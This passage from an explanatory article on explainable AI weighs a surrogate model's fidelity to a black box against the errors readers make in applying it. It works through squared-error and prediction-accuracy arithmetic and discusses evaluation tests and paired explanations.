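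Both sides are describing errors in what the reader believes about the black box, so the errors can be combined. If the reader's slips average zero and are unrelated to the surrogate's errors, the reader's mean squared error is the surrogate's mean squared error plus the variance of the slips. On the worked example's original square, the linear surrogate's typical error is 0.730 and the full quadratic's is zero. The quadratic is therefore better for the reader unless its extra terms cause additional slips of about 0.73, which is a lot for a formula with three terms. On the quarter-width square, additional slips of 0.046 would cancel the gain.

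The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no predictions. Slack and colleagues' participants used a tree correctly 77% of the time. If the tree agreed with the black box on 90% of inputs, such readers would predict the black box's output correctly 72% of the time. Perfect fidelity would raise this only to 77%. If the tree were easier to use and they applied it correctly 87% of the time, they would reach 80% with fidelity still at 90%. These participants were online workers dealing with abstract numbers. A loan officer who uses the same kind of explanation every day would probably make fewer mistakes and benefit more from higher fidelity.

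*Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) describes a test that captures both sources of error. Participants see an explanation and then predict what the model will do with a randomly altered input. The test balances cases where the model is right with cases where it is wrong, so people can't succeed just by knowing the true answer. They must also make a prediction for every input, so an explanation that covers only a few has no advantage. None of the experiments above used such a test on additive curves or lists of interactions, so they provide little evidence of how HF-LIME's splines or SPEX's word sets would compare with a tree.

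A reader might not have to choose one surrogate. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations* (2025) proposes pairing an explanation with a second one that corrects likely misreadings of the first. In the worked example, the linear surrogate could come with one extra sentence: v raises the output when u is positive and lowers it when u is negative. This is much shorter than a full quadratic in ten features, and it corrects the belief that v is irrelevant. Finding the right sentence still requires a richer surrogate, but the reader doesn't have to see that surrogate.
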